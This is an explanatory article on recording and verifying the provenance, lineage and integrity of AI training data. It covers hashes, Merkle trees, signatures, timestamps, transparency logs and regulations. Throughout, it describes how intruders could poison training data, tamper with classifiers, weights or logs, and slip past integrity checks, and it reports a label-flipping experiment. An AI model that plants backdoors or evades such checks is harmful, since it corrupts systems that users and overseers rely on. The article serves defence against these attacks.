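# Provenance and chain of custody for AI training data, and what backups can prove about it

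## What does it mean to say that training data is clean?

A large language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers called weights. The developer collects an enormous amount of text, the training data, and a training process adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting how that text continues. Anyone who can change the text can therefore change the model. Adding or changing training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants is called poisoning. It is one reason developers, their customers and, after a break-in, investigators want to know a dataset's history.

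Data engineers and security teams mean different things by "clean" data. To an engineer, it means tidy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, describes pipelines that turn raw data into "cleaned, plain text documents", with most of the duplicates removed. To a security team, it means that nobody has planted or changed anything in the data to make a model trained on it misbehave. A well-written page containing one malicious instruction is therefore clean to an engineer but not to a security team. Only the security meaning matters for questions of tampering, and it is much harder to establish that data is clean in that sense.

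### How a web page ends up in a model

A web page on how to set up a home router might be about 4 kilobytes, or 600 to 700 words. Most developers do not publish enough for an outsider to trace such a page into a model, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the path of web text into the Olmo 3 models, with counts at nearly every step.

In the first step, collection, the Olmo team took the page from Common Crawl rather than from the router site itself. Common Crawl is an organisation that copies large parts of the web and publishes the copies in periodic dumps, of which the team used 104. A program then extracted the readable text from the HTML. For some of the dumps, another project, DCLM, had already done this, and the team used DCLM's output. So one or two outside parties may have handled the page before the developer received it.

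The team then filtered 252.6 billion documents down to 38.8 billion by removing pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols, repetition or common spam phrases, and pages in languages other than English. None of these filters checks for deliberate planting, and the router page would pass them all with or without a malicious sentence.

Deduplication removed a surprising number of documents. The team first compared hashes (short fingerprints, explained below) of the documents' text to find exact copies, which cut the pool to 12.8 billion. It then grouped near-identical pages and kept only the most recently crawled page from each group, leaving 9.8 billion. Under that rule, a slightly altered copy of the router page on another site would replace the original if the crawler reached the copy later. Finally, the team cut out long strings that occurred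 many times across documents, such as headers and footers, which left 9.7 billion documents. Because this last step edits the text itself, a surviving document may not match any page that was ever published.

In the next step, labelling, small classifier programs sorted the Olmo documents into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. Such classifiers have their own provenance. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a project that first labelled 5,000 Chinese samples by hand and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model as part of building one quality filter. For topic labels, the project trained a small classifier on annotations from a large model. Anyone who tampers with a classifier can change which pages reach the model without altering the pages themselves.

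Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model trains on. Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different proportions and used their measured performance to predict the best ones. The final mix included 3.15 billion of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, so the router page had roughly a one-in-three chance of being included. Pages with high quality scores had better odds, and the team deliberately repeated some high-quality text.

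Tokenising converts the text into tokens, which are short pieces of words, each with a number. *OLMo* (2024) describes a six-step pipeline for an earlier model of the same family, in which tokenising is the last step, after mixing.

The next stage is training, which *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually precisely for a small model trained by the company Gensyn. The software joined documents end to end with a separator between them and sliced the stream into windows of about 4,100 tokens, so a page could begin in one window and finish in the next. A single starting number, the seed, fixed the order of everything. The run took 80,957 steps, and for most of it, each step fed the model about 4.7 million tokens and then adjusted the weights once.

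### What comes after the web text, and what else is worth tampering with

The resulting model continues text but is not yet much of an assistant. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much smaller and more carefully chosen data. For Olmo 3, this data included worked examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers to the same request, and problems for the model to practise on and be scored. Other models wrote part of this material, and a record of that part's source has to name the model that produced it.

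Training data also includes human feedback. Paid raters compare answers, users press a thumbs-up button, and the developer trains on the results. This data arrives late in training and comes from many people. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies, recommends protecting user feedback in the same way as any other training data.

An intruder can also target assets other than the data. The finished weights are one file (or a few hundred), and an intruder who can edit them doesn't need to touch the data. The same is true of checkpoints, the copies of the weights saved during training so that a run can restart after a crash. Open-1B's developers released one for every 100 steps. A one-line change to the code or configuration can point a run at a different directory of documents, or alter the seed or the data mix. Investigators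 rely on logs to work out what happened, so an intruder has a motive to edit those too.

Scale makes all of this harder. An example corpus might hold one billion documents of about 4 kilobytes each, or 4 terabytes in total. That document size is realistic, since documents in the deduplicated Olmo web pool average about 3.8 kilobytes. The pool totals 36.5 trillion bytes, about nine times the size of the example corpus. At the pool's ratio of bytes to tokens, the example corpus would hold about 0.9 trillion tokens. It would fit on one large disk, but no team of people could read it.

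### The vocabulary

Provenance means where data came from and who produced it, though usage varies a good deal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives both a narrow definition, metadata about the source of the data, and a broad one that adds ownership, location and every later change. IBM's definition, which RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes, also covers the data's later "processes and transformations".

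It is more useful to keep a separate word, lineage, for the recorded sequence of later steps that turned source data into the data used for training. Shared Assessments' *Data Lineage and Data Provenance* (2020) uses NIST's phrase for it, the "history of processing of a data element". For the router page, provenance covers the site, its author and the crawl that copied it, while lineage covers the extraction, filters, footer removal, quality score and place in the mix.

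Chain of custody, a concept from criminal evidence, is an unbroken record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. NIST's *chain of custody* entry requires the name of each person who handled the evidence, the date and time of each transfer, and the purpose. A separate NIST lexicon for forensic science, under NIST's *Chain Of Custody*, says the record should cover the period from collection to the item's final return or disposal. Keeping the record unbroken is the hardest part. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to check their logs for gaps in transactions or access, since a gap can break the chain. A dataset can have excellent lineage but no chain of custody, for example when every processing step is on file but nobody logged which of the forty engineers with write access to the storage bucket used it.

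A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. In practice, it changes whenever the data changes. Changing one comma in the router page, for example, produces a completely different hash. Two people can confirm that they hold the same bytes by comparing hashes, without sending each other the data.

To sign data digitally, the holder of a secret key computes a signature, usually from the data's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that secret key for exactly those bytes. The check does not show whether the signer had read the data or had stolen the key.

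A snapshot is the state of a dataset or storage system at one moment. The Storage Networking Industry Association (SNIA) dictionary defines it as "a point in time copy of a defined collection of data".

### Four claims, often run together

Somebody who vouches for a training set may be making any of these claims:

1. Source: the data came from where its record states.
2. Unaltered: the data has exactly the same bytes as it had on a stated date.
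3. Trained on: this is the data that the developer actually used to train the model.
4. Clean: the data contains nothing planted or changed to make a model trained on it misbehave.

The NSA guidance also has separate requirements that the data not be tampered with and that it contain no malicious content. The four claims are independent, and each holds in some ordinary case where the other three fail.

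Suppose a developer downloads router manuals from the manufacturer and records that source. An intruder later deletes every warning against sharing the administrator password, hoping for a model that gives careless advice. The recorded source is still true, because every remaining sentence came from the manufacturer. But the files no longer match what the developer downloaded, and the change was malicious. And if the training job read an old directory instead by mistake, the model wasn't trained on these files at all.

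A data vendor could sell a corpus as encyclopedia text when it comes from a forum that the vendor controls and contains planted passages. If the developer hashes the files on 1 March and gets the same hashes on 1 June, the corpus has not changed between those dates. It is still mislabelled and poisoned, and the developer may have trained on something else.

For the training claim, suppose a log records the hash of every batch as it enters the model. The night before the run, an intruder replaced the text in one file with his own and left the old label on it. The log still accurately records what the developer trained on, even though that included a file that was altered, falsely labelled and malicious.

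Clean data can also fail every other test. A collection of harmless old novels is still clean even if a student uploads it under the name of the wrong library, a colleague corrects the spelling a month later, and the model supposedly trained on it was in fact trained on newspapers.

The training claim tends to be inexact even when everyone is honest. Ettinger and colleagues call the mixes they released "reconstructions" of the data sampled during training, and their larger model stopped after 5.5 trillion of a planned 5.93 trillion tokens. Open-1B trained on 400 billion tokens from a dataset of about 450 billion, and its software skipped ten steps after two odd batches. In both projects, the dataset is closely related to the data the model learned from, but they are not the same set of bytes.

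Open-1B also shows the difference between proving which data a model was trained on and proving that the data is clean. Donaghy and colleagues built their training run so that outsiders can recompute any step and check that the result matches exactly. They argue that without this, publishing the weights, data and recipe does not show that the data produced the weights. If their method works as described, it would expose a developer who trained on undisclosed documents. They acknowledge that it does not remove biases from the model. It also would not flag a malicious page in the disclosed data, and they cite earlier work showing that a few data points can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour. They assembled the corpus from four public datasets, added three simple filters and otherwise relied on the dataset makers' own filtering. The exact record therefore begins only when they received those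 datasets.

### Why a backup is not automatically evidence

A backup is a copy kept apart from the working data so that someone can restore that data, and all the standard definitions include this purpose. NIST's *backup* entry describes a copy of files and programs "made to facilitate recovery if necessary". SNIA's entry also requires the copy to capture the source data in a consistent state, because a copy taken halfway through a write may not restore properly.

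A backup that serves recovery well can be poor evidence that data is unaltered. Recovery needs a recent, complete copy that loads quickly. To show that data is unaltered, an investigator needs a copy from before the suspected tampering, which may be months old, along with a trustworthy date, a record of everyone who could have written to the copy since, and some assurance that the suspect was not among them. The usual backup schedules suit recovery better than evidence. The Society of American Archivists notes in its dictionary that automated backups can include the automatic expiration of older versions. This saves money and does not harm recovery, but the expired version may be the only one from before an intruder gained access.

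Some copies are also less independent than they look. One kind of snapshot, as SNIA defines it, stores only the blocks that differ from an existing full copy. Damage to the full copy therefore damages the snapshot too, and an investigator can learn very little about the blocks they share by comparing the two. Preserving digital evidence is a separate discipline, and NIST (2022) wrote guidance on it for evidence managers, who routinely work with custody records. The people who run backups for a training cluster are usually responsible for restarting the run quickly.

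## How is the history of a training dataset recorded?

A copy of a dataset preserves its contents at one moment. An investigator can rarely tell from the copy alone which programs produced it, in what order, or on whose instructions, so somebody has to record this during the work. The record may be anything from a paragraph on a download page to a signed file that software produces at every step.

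### The parts of a record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, published a general vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It describes any history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent has some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a running program.

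Because an entity has fixed aspects, a changed thing can count as a new entity. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge may be recorded as two entities, the car in Boston and the car in Cambridge. Likewise, a corpus before deduplication and the corpus after it are two entities, even if engineers call both "the web data" and the new version overwrites the old one on disk.

Suppose the developer of the example corpus of one billion documents removes the duplicates. A record of that step might look like this (the values are invented and the hashes shortened):

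| Field | Recorded value | Place in PROV |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input hash | 9f2c…41ab, for 1,000,000,000 documents (4.0 TB) | Entity that the activity used |
| Code version | Git commit 7d1e…08c3 | Plan |
| Parameters | Exact matches, then near-matches at similarity 0.8 or above; keep the most recently crawled copy | Plan |
| Output hash | c05b…77d2, for 760,000,000 documents (3.0 TB) | Entity that the activity produced |
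| Operator | Account "dedup-prod", started by engineer R. Osei | Program acting on behalf of a person |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 09:14 to 17:52 UTC | Start and end of the activity |

Each hash here is computed from a manifest, which lists the dataset's files or records and the hash of each one. Git is the program most developers use to keep versions of code, and a commit is one saved version.

The output hash of each step should equal the input hash of the next. If the filtering job on 3 March has any input hash other than c05b…77d2, an investigator knows that something changed the corpus overnight without being recorded.

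The record does not identify the 240 million documents that the step removed. If the router page is missing from the output, nobody can tell from the table whether the program dropped it as a duplicate or lost it to a bug. To answer questions about individual pages, the developer would also have to keep the hash of each removed document beside the hash of the copy that replaced it. With 32-byte hashes, this would take about 15 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the size of the corpus.

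Under W3C's definitions, such a table can mislead in two ways. First, a plan is the set of steps an agent *intended*, which may differ from what was done. If Osei edited the script on the machine that morning and never committed the edit to Git, the commit in the record is not the code that ran. Second, an activity can use one entity and produce another without the first influencing the second. For example, a filtering job can load a blocklist but, because of a bug, never apply it, and the record would still correctly list the blocklist as an input.

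### Tools that fix which data it was

Some tools are built around hashes. DVC, an open-source program for versioning datasets alongside code, stores files by content address, meaning that a file's hash determines where it is stored. When an engineer adds a file, DVC hashes it, places it in the cache, and writes a small text file with the hash, size and path. The engineer saves the text file in Git, so each version of the code is linked to exact data. For a directory, DVC stores the hashes of all the files inside, which amounts to a manifest. The default hash is MD5, which detects accidental changes but is poor protection against a malicious supplier, because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

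DVC's text file also has a field for the data's source, but DVC fills it in only when the engineer fetches the data with one of two import commands. If the engineer copies a file from a colleague's disk and adds it by hand, DVC records the file's hash but not its source, unless the engineer types one in.

Rehashing a large corpus after each edit would be wasteful. lakeFS, which adds version control to large storage systems, avoids this by grouping objects into ranges, storing each range under its own hash, and keeping one top-level list of the ranges. This is a two-layer Merkle tree, in which one hash depends on everything beneath it. When a commit changes one object in a billion, the case lakeFS's designers had in mind, only the affected range and the top-level list need rewriting.

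Table formats such as Apache Iceberg create a numbered snapshot with each write, so that a later job can read the table as it was at that point. The software assigns the number rather than computing it from the contents, so the number is only as reliable as the table's own bookkeeping. Routine maintenance often deletes old snapshots to save space.

All of these tools can establish which version of the data a job read. If the engineer defines the job as a pipeline stage, DVC also lists the code and parameters alongside the data as dependencies. That covers the first four rows of the table. To establish the operator and the time, the developer would have to rely on the name and date in the Git commit, which whoever makes the commit can set to anything.

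### Tools that record the work as it happens

Engineers forget to write things down, so other tools collect the record automatically. OpenLineage is an open standard for messages that data-processing software sends whenever a job starts or finishes. OpenLineage's *Object Model* has three core parts: the job (a defined piece of work), the run (one execution of a job) and the dataset. Optional fields can add details such as the Git version of the code. The example message in OpenLineage's *Facets & Extensibility* holds the time, the run's identifier, the database query, and the names and columns of the input and output tables.

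OpenLineage names a dataset after its physical location, so if an intruder replaces a file, the new file has the same name as the old one. An optional field can hold a version, such as an Iceberg snapshot number, when the storage system provides one. Another optional field can hold the output's row count and size in bytes, but neither changes if an intruder swaps a sentence in the router page for another of equal length.

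The links between datasets can be wrong too. In *Toward More Precise Lineage*, Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, who work on OpenLineage, describe a job that copies table A into table C and table B into table D. OpenLineage's original rule connects every input to every output, so a reader infers four links, two of them false. They also list transfers that the original model could not express, including data that one job hands to another in memory without saving it. They proposed a field for stating links explicitly, and OpenLineage has since documented it. After a poisoning incident, a false link would lead the developer to throw away good data, and a missing link could leave poisoned data in use.

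MLflow2PROV extracts a lineage record of the training run itself from tools that developers already use to log experiments. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a minimal burden on practitioners. *yProv4ML* (2025) presents a software library that saves its records directly in W3C's format. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists the learning rate, model size, checkpoints and source code as typical contents. The records don't show what each training example contributed, which *yProv4ML* leaves to future work.

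Most of this provenance capture is coarse. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) notes that some tools track only whole files, and describes finer methods that follow individual values through each preparation step. Users can limit the detailed capture to the steps they care about most. For web text, the useful level of detail is probably the document, because an attacker plants documents and a developer would want to remove them.

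### Descriptions and signed statements

People choosing a dataset usually see a description of it and none of these logs. The best-known format for such descriptions is *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. It is a questionnaire about why someone made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is suitable for. Croissant, a format that the industry group MLCommons released in 2024, records similar information in a form that software can read and has a place for each file's hash. *DebugLM* (2026) finds that provenance work on language models still relies mainly on static documents of this general kind.

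A datasheet can be accurate and thorough but describe an old version of the data. In *Attestream*, Oda (2026) calls datasheets voluntary documentation "without authenticity guarantees". This is fair, since anyone who can edit a datasheet can change the history it records. An attestation addresses this lack of authenticity guarantees. It is a signed statement that a named step produced a named output from named inputs, and it contains the output's hash, so nobody can reuse the attestation for a different file undetected.

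For training runs, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, set out six claims that a developer should sign:

1. Data lineage: which datasets, in which versions or with which hashes, and the rules for sampling from them.
2. Code lineage: the training scripts, configuration and commits.
3. Dependencies and environment: the exact software libraries and the hash of the packaged system they ran in.
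4. Hyperparameters: the optimiser, learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, in hashed form.
5. Compute context: the type of chip and the versions of its drivers and tools, also hashed.
6. Run metadata: start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and the hashes of the output files.

The developer can keep some items secret by recording only their hashes. An outsider cannot read the learning rate from its hash, but if the developer later discloses the settings, the outsider can check that they are the ones the developer signed for. The list has no entry for the operator, and the signature identifies only whoever signed, which may be an automated account.

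In Tan and colleagues' design, a program at the entrance to the trusted environment checks these claims and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model or dataset. They expect signed records to be missing quite often, so the program quarantines a model or dataset when there is too little evidence. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the design but no results yet, which is typical of the field. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of such controls in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings.

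A signature also doesn't make the statement true. In the patented mechanism that Oda co-invented, for example, the seller and buyer of a data stream both sign each delivery, and the buyer must register the hash of a model made from that delivery before the next one arrives. Oda lists fabricated registrations among the threats and accepts that the ledger cannot establish that a registered model really learned from the data, because the hash could be of any file.

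### Where the record breaks

The simplest break in the chain of custody is a change that nobody logged. For example, an engineer might strip broken characters from three files and save them in place. If the developer hashed the data at the steps before and after the edit, the mismatch will show, but if the developer hashes only the finished corpus, the edit becomes part of the official version without a trace.

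Opt-outs fail when they come after the crawl. A site owner can ask crawlers to avoid certain pages by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler reads that file when it visits. C4, a widely used training corpus, comes from a crawl in April 2019. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) estimated that new restrictions between 2023 and 2024 closed off more than 5% of C4's text and more than 28% of its most actively maintained sources. Those restrictions had no effect on the copies developers already held.

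Deduplication can also make an opt-out fail. Under the Olmo rule of keeping the most recently crawled copy, the surviving copy of the router page may be on another site. If the manufacturer then opts out and the developer applies the opt-out list by web address, the list won't match that copy and the text stays in the dataset. Applying the list before deduplication would not help, because it would remove only the manufacturer's own page and leave the other site's copy. The developer has to store the address of each removed copy with the copy that was kept, so that an opt-out for any of those addresses also removes the kept copy. The record should also include the version of the list and the step that applied it.

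Provenance records can also fail to identify individual human raters. W3C allows a record to name the responsible party at whatever level of detail suits its purpose. In its example, a student publishes a web page for a university department, and it may not matter which student it was, but for training data the individual can matter very much. If a developer buys 50,000 comparisons from a labelling contractor and records only the contractor's name, it cannot later separate one bribed rater's work from everyone else's. Recording a code number for the rater beside each comparison would make this possible, and the code need not reveal who the rater is.

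Synthetic data is generated by a model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the provenance of generated text as the prompt, the context and the model version. A record of all three still doesn't show what data the model was trained on, which may be secret. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, describe this as unknown sources "growing to a second layer". They see a similar risk when developers use a language model to label or filter data.

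Finally, metadata gets lost when people copy datasets from site to site. The best measurements of this concern licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their origins and compared their licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the error rate was above 50%. A 2024 follow-up, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap*, audited nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences, but over 80% of the source content in widely used datasets had non-commercial restrictions.

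These figures are two to three years old and describe public datasets. A laboratory's internal records may be much better. But a licence is one short field with legal consequences, and if it is lost after a few rounds of copying, the record of who ran the deduplication script in 2021 has probably been lost too.

### What governments ask for

The NSA (2025) issued the most demanding recommendations in May 2025, jointly with CISA, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend a signed provenance database with an append-only ledger of changes, so that no single party can rewrite the history undetected. The organisation should sign each dataset on receiving it, and anyone who later revises the data should sign the revision. Lasting changes to an item go in as new entries, and the old entry stays in place.

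When a training run opens the database, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the NSA advises the organisation to abort the training and audit the whole database for modifications. This is full verification because a failed check has a consequence, but the procedure is voluntary. The agencies also concede that an organisation may need to delete older material, which is awkward to do in an append-only ledger.

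The guidance relies more on disclosure for data from outside. Suppliers should certify that their datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data, but they could honestly do so without ever having looked for any.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers training data for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must manage the data's origin, collection, labelling and cleaning, examine it for bias, and keep it as free of errors as possible. They must also describe its provenance in their technical documentation, and Article 15 requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Most of these providers assess their own compliance, but regulators can demand access to the datasets, so outside verification is possible but not routine. The EU has delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest, according to *EU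 Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026).

The other duty, disclosure, is already in force. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. They use the template to list the main datasets and the most heavily used web domains. According to the Act's recitals, the EU's AI Office should check that a provider has met the duty without reviewing the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

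California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is also a disclosure law. Developers who offer generative AI systems to Californians must post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover a dozen items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be given as a range), the collection dates, any cleaning or modification, and any use of synthetic data. The statute does not require hashes, signatures or an outside audit, so a developer could post a complete summary without knowing that an intruder had altered the corpus.

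## How can anyone check that a dataset or its record has not been altered?

To find out whether a dataset has changed, a developer compares it with a value computed from it earlier, such as a hash. The comparison is easy, and the difficulty is in keeping the earlier value where an intruder cannot change it too and proving its age to other people. Developers can add protection in layers: a hash for each document, one hash over all of them, a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in a public log.

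### From a billion hashes to one

The simplest check needs only a manifest, a list of the documents' hashes. The developer of the example corpus uses SHA-256, a standard hash function, to compute a 32-byte hash of each of the one billion documents, and stores the hashes in a 32-gigabyte manifest. To check the corpus later, a program reads all 4 terabytes, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. At 2 gigabytes a second, this takes about 33 minutes, and any mismatch identifies the document that changed.

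Hashes also protect downloads. Some public datasets come only as a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the items. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker can take over an expired domain on such a list and serve altered data from it (cited in Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*). If the list includes a hash of each item, the user's software can reject the altered data.

A manifest of hashes stored beside the data is nearly useless against an intruder. Anyone who can overwrite a page in the dataset can probably overwrite its hash too, and the altered page will then pass the check. The developer needs a reference copy of the hashes somewhere the intruder cannot write to. The full list takes up 32 gigabytes, which is awkward to send to an auditor or attach to a contract, but a Merkle tree reduces it to a single 32-byte root hash.

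To build the tree, a program hashes the documents' hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the Merkle root. Real hashes are too long to work by hand, so suppose a hash is a two-digit number. The rule for combining x on the left with y on the right is to calculate 3x + 7y and keep the last two digits. Four documents, A to D, have the hashes 12, 45, 83 and 60:

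| Value | Calculation | Original | After an edit to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of A | | 12 | 12 |
| Hash of B | | 45 | 45 |
| Hash of C | | 83 | 84 |
| Hash of D | | 60 | 60 |
| Left pair | 3A + 7B | 351, so 51 | 51 |
| Right pair | 3C + 7D | 669, so 69 | 672, so 72 |
| Root | 3 × left + 7 × right | 636, so 36 | 657, so 57 |

An auditor who wrote down 36 in March will notice the edit to C. The auditor can also check C without seeing the other documents. The developer sends C and two numbers: 60, the hash of C's neighbour, and 51, the value for the left pair. The auditor hashes C to get 83, then combines 83 and 60 to get 69. Combining 51 and 69 gives 36, which matches the root.

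With hashes this short, an intruder could try different versions of C until one hashed to 83, which would take about a hundred attempts. SHA-256 has roughly 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Each doubling of the number of documents adds one level to the tree, so a billion documents need 30 levels. A proof that the router page was in the example corpus takes about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Updating the root after one document is edited also takes about 30 hashes.

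Proving that a page is absent is harder. If the developer sorts the manifest by hash, two adjacent entries can show that the router page's hash is missing, because it would fall between them. But the site owner has to trust that somebody checked the sorting. The proof also rules out only that exact version of the page, so a copy with one extra comma could still be in the corpus.

A root also protects only what the developer put into the hashes at the bottom of the tree. If those hashes cover only the text, an intruder can change a document's recorded source or quality score without changing the root. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) addresses this problem for a set of labelled sound recordings by hashing each recording's identifier and label together with the hashes of its audio file and the features computed from it. Changing a label then changes the root, even if the recording is intact.

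### Who signed the root, and when

An intruder who can replace the data, the manifest and the stored root can make all three match. A signature on the root prevents this, as long as the intruder can't reach the secret key. One signature covers all billion documents, so users can check a copy from any source, including a mirror site they don't trust.

An intruder can still reuse an old signature. Suppose the developer finds a malicious page in the February version of the corpus, removes it and signs a new root in March. If an intruder then restores the February files and their signature, the signature will still be valid. To detect the swap, the engineer has to give the training job the March root and have it reject any other, even one the developer signed.

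Anyone who steals the secret key can sign any root, and an insider may not need to steal it. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's AI models. Requiring two people to sign makes this harder, but they can still approve a corpus that neither has inspected.

If a signing key is stolen, the developer can revoke it, but may already have used it for hundreds of legitimate signatures. Those made before the theft are still good, but they are hard to identify because the date in an ordinary signature comes from the signer's own computer. A thief can sign a poisoned corpus in June and date the signature March. An employee can also backdate a signature to make a June edit look like part of the original.

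RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, addresses this kind of backdating by adding a time-stamping authority. The developer sends the authority only a hash of the signature, so the authority never sees the data. The authority returns a signed token containing that hash, the time by its own clock and a serial number. If a thief took the key on 10 May, a token from April proves that the signature existed before the theft. Whoever checks the signature has to require a token, because otherwise someone backdating a signature could leave it out.

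A timestamp can only help detect changes made after it was issued. If the developer collects the corpus in March but first gets a token in June, the token gives no evidence about what happened in April or May. The authority could also collude with the developer or lose its key, so a cautious developer might use two authorities. Because tokens are private, a dishonest developer could get them for five versions of a corpus on the same day and later produce whichever one is convenient.

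Dahme warns that a large quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today. An attacker could save signed manifests now and forge provenance records years later. He therefore uses ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 to resist such computers. Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum computers than current signature schemes, so if several independent parties have kept a root since 2026, it will still be useful evidence even if nobody trusts the original signature any more.

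### Public logs

The operator of a transparency log adds entries to a list, builds a Merkle tree over it and regularly publishes a signed root, which those parties can keep. The best-known transparency logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Domain owners can search these logs for certificates that somebody else obtained in their domain's name.

The operator can prove that earlier entries are unchanged. Suppose the four hashes in the table are log entries. In March the log contained only A and B, and its root was 51. By June it also contained C and D, and its root was 36. The operator supplies 69, the value for the new pair, and anyone who kept the March root can check that 51 and 69 combine to give 36. If the operator had altered A after March, a real hash function would leave no practical way to find a number that made the check pass.

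This works only if someone has kept the March root. The operator could also show one version of the log to auditors and another to a victim, so users in different places need to compare the roots they receive. Dahme suggests publishing a dataset's root in Git, certificate logs or blockchains. Git is a weak choice on its own because whoever controls a repository can replace its history, and outsiders will notice only if they have kept copies.

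A log can also contain false entries. Someone who steals the developer's key can log a signature for a poisoned corpus, and the entry will stay there permanently. But if users accept only logged signatures, the thief has to log the signature publicly, where the developer can find it by watching for entries it did not make. The append-only ledger that the NSA recommends is likewise of little use unless someone reads it.

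Sigstore, an open-source signing service, combines several of these layers. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, and a trusted timestamp shows that it was made before the certificate expired. Signers don't have to protect a key for years, but an intruder who takes over an account can sign as its owner.

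Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer applied Sigstore to AI models in a library that reached version 1.0 in April 2025. The library hashes the files in a model's directory and signs the resulting manifest, and a developer could do the same for a directory of training data. Many downloads offer less protection. Gan and Ghodsi note that providers can list a checksum for each file on a model's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but users have no certain way to verify what the provider wrote.

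### What checking costs, and when to do it

Developers may skip a check that slows down training. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, a computer's ordinary processor. Their system, Sentry, hashes the data or weights once they reach the GPU, the chip that performs most of the training computation.

Sentry's fastest Merkle-tree design hashed whole models 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU did. The gains were smallest with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The CPU processed each model as one continuous stream, so some of the gain probably comes from splitting the work into pieces, which the 64-core CPU in the test could also have done.

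For datasets, Sentry adds hashes together instead of building a tree. As each batch loads, it hashes every item and adds the result to a running total for the item's supplier. The total is the same in any order, so it still works when training software shuffles the data, as it usually does. After the last batch, Sentry uses the total to check the supplier's signature. On a set of 40,000 short texts, with small batches, checking took 5% of the data-loading time, compared with 76% on the CPU. On 50,000 small images, it took 13%, compared with 41%. These are small tests, since the example corpus has 20,000 times as many items as the image set.

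A sum of hashes gives an attacker more ways to hide a change than a hash tree does. If two documents have the hashes 10 and 20, an attacker can replace them with two whose hashes are 13 and 17, and the total is still 30. Long hashes make such combinations hard to find, which is why the Facebook library on which Gan and Ghodsi based their method normally uses totals of 2,048 bytes. Sentry's totals are 64 bytes, which looks short if an attacker can replace thousands of documents at once.

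Sentry also detects alterations only after the last batch has loaded. By then the model has already trained on the altered documents, and the developer has to discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Dahme's pipeline checks the root before it loads anything and stops if the root is wrong. But an intruder can still swap a file after the check and before the training job reads it, and a run that lasts weeks leaves plenty of time for this.

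A developer could avoid both problems by checking the manifest against the signed root, and then checking each document against the manifest as it loads. The training cluster would need to keep the whole 32-gigabyte manifest available, but that is small compared with 4 terabytes of text.

Dahme's experiment shows why it's worth checking labels as well as files. He trained a small model to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 recordings of road junctions in Melbourne, then relabelled 48 of the trucks as cars. Averaged over three training runs, the poisoned model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings, so failing to recognise any of them can lower overall accuracy by only about three percentage points. When Dahme turned on the Merkle check, the pipeline reported a mismatch and stopped.

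Dahme's numbers need some caution. In one row of results, he reports flipping 192 truck labels, although the training set contained only about 182 trucks. If the original model recognised most trucks, losing nearly all of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about two points, but it didn't change. Dahme also shows the halt only as a single error message, without measuring its overhead or how often legitimate corrections would trigger it. The check doesn't depend on these figures, since changing any label will change the root.

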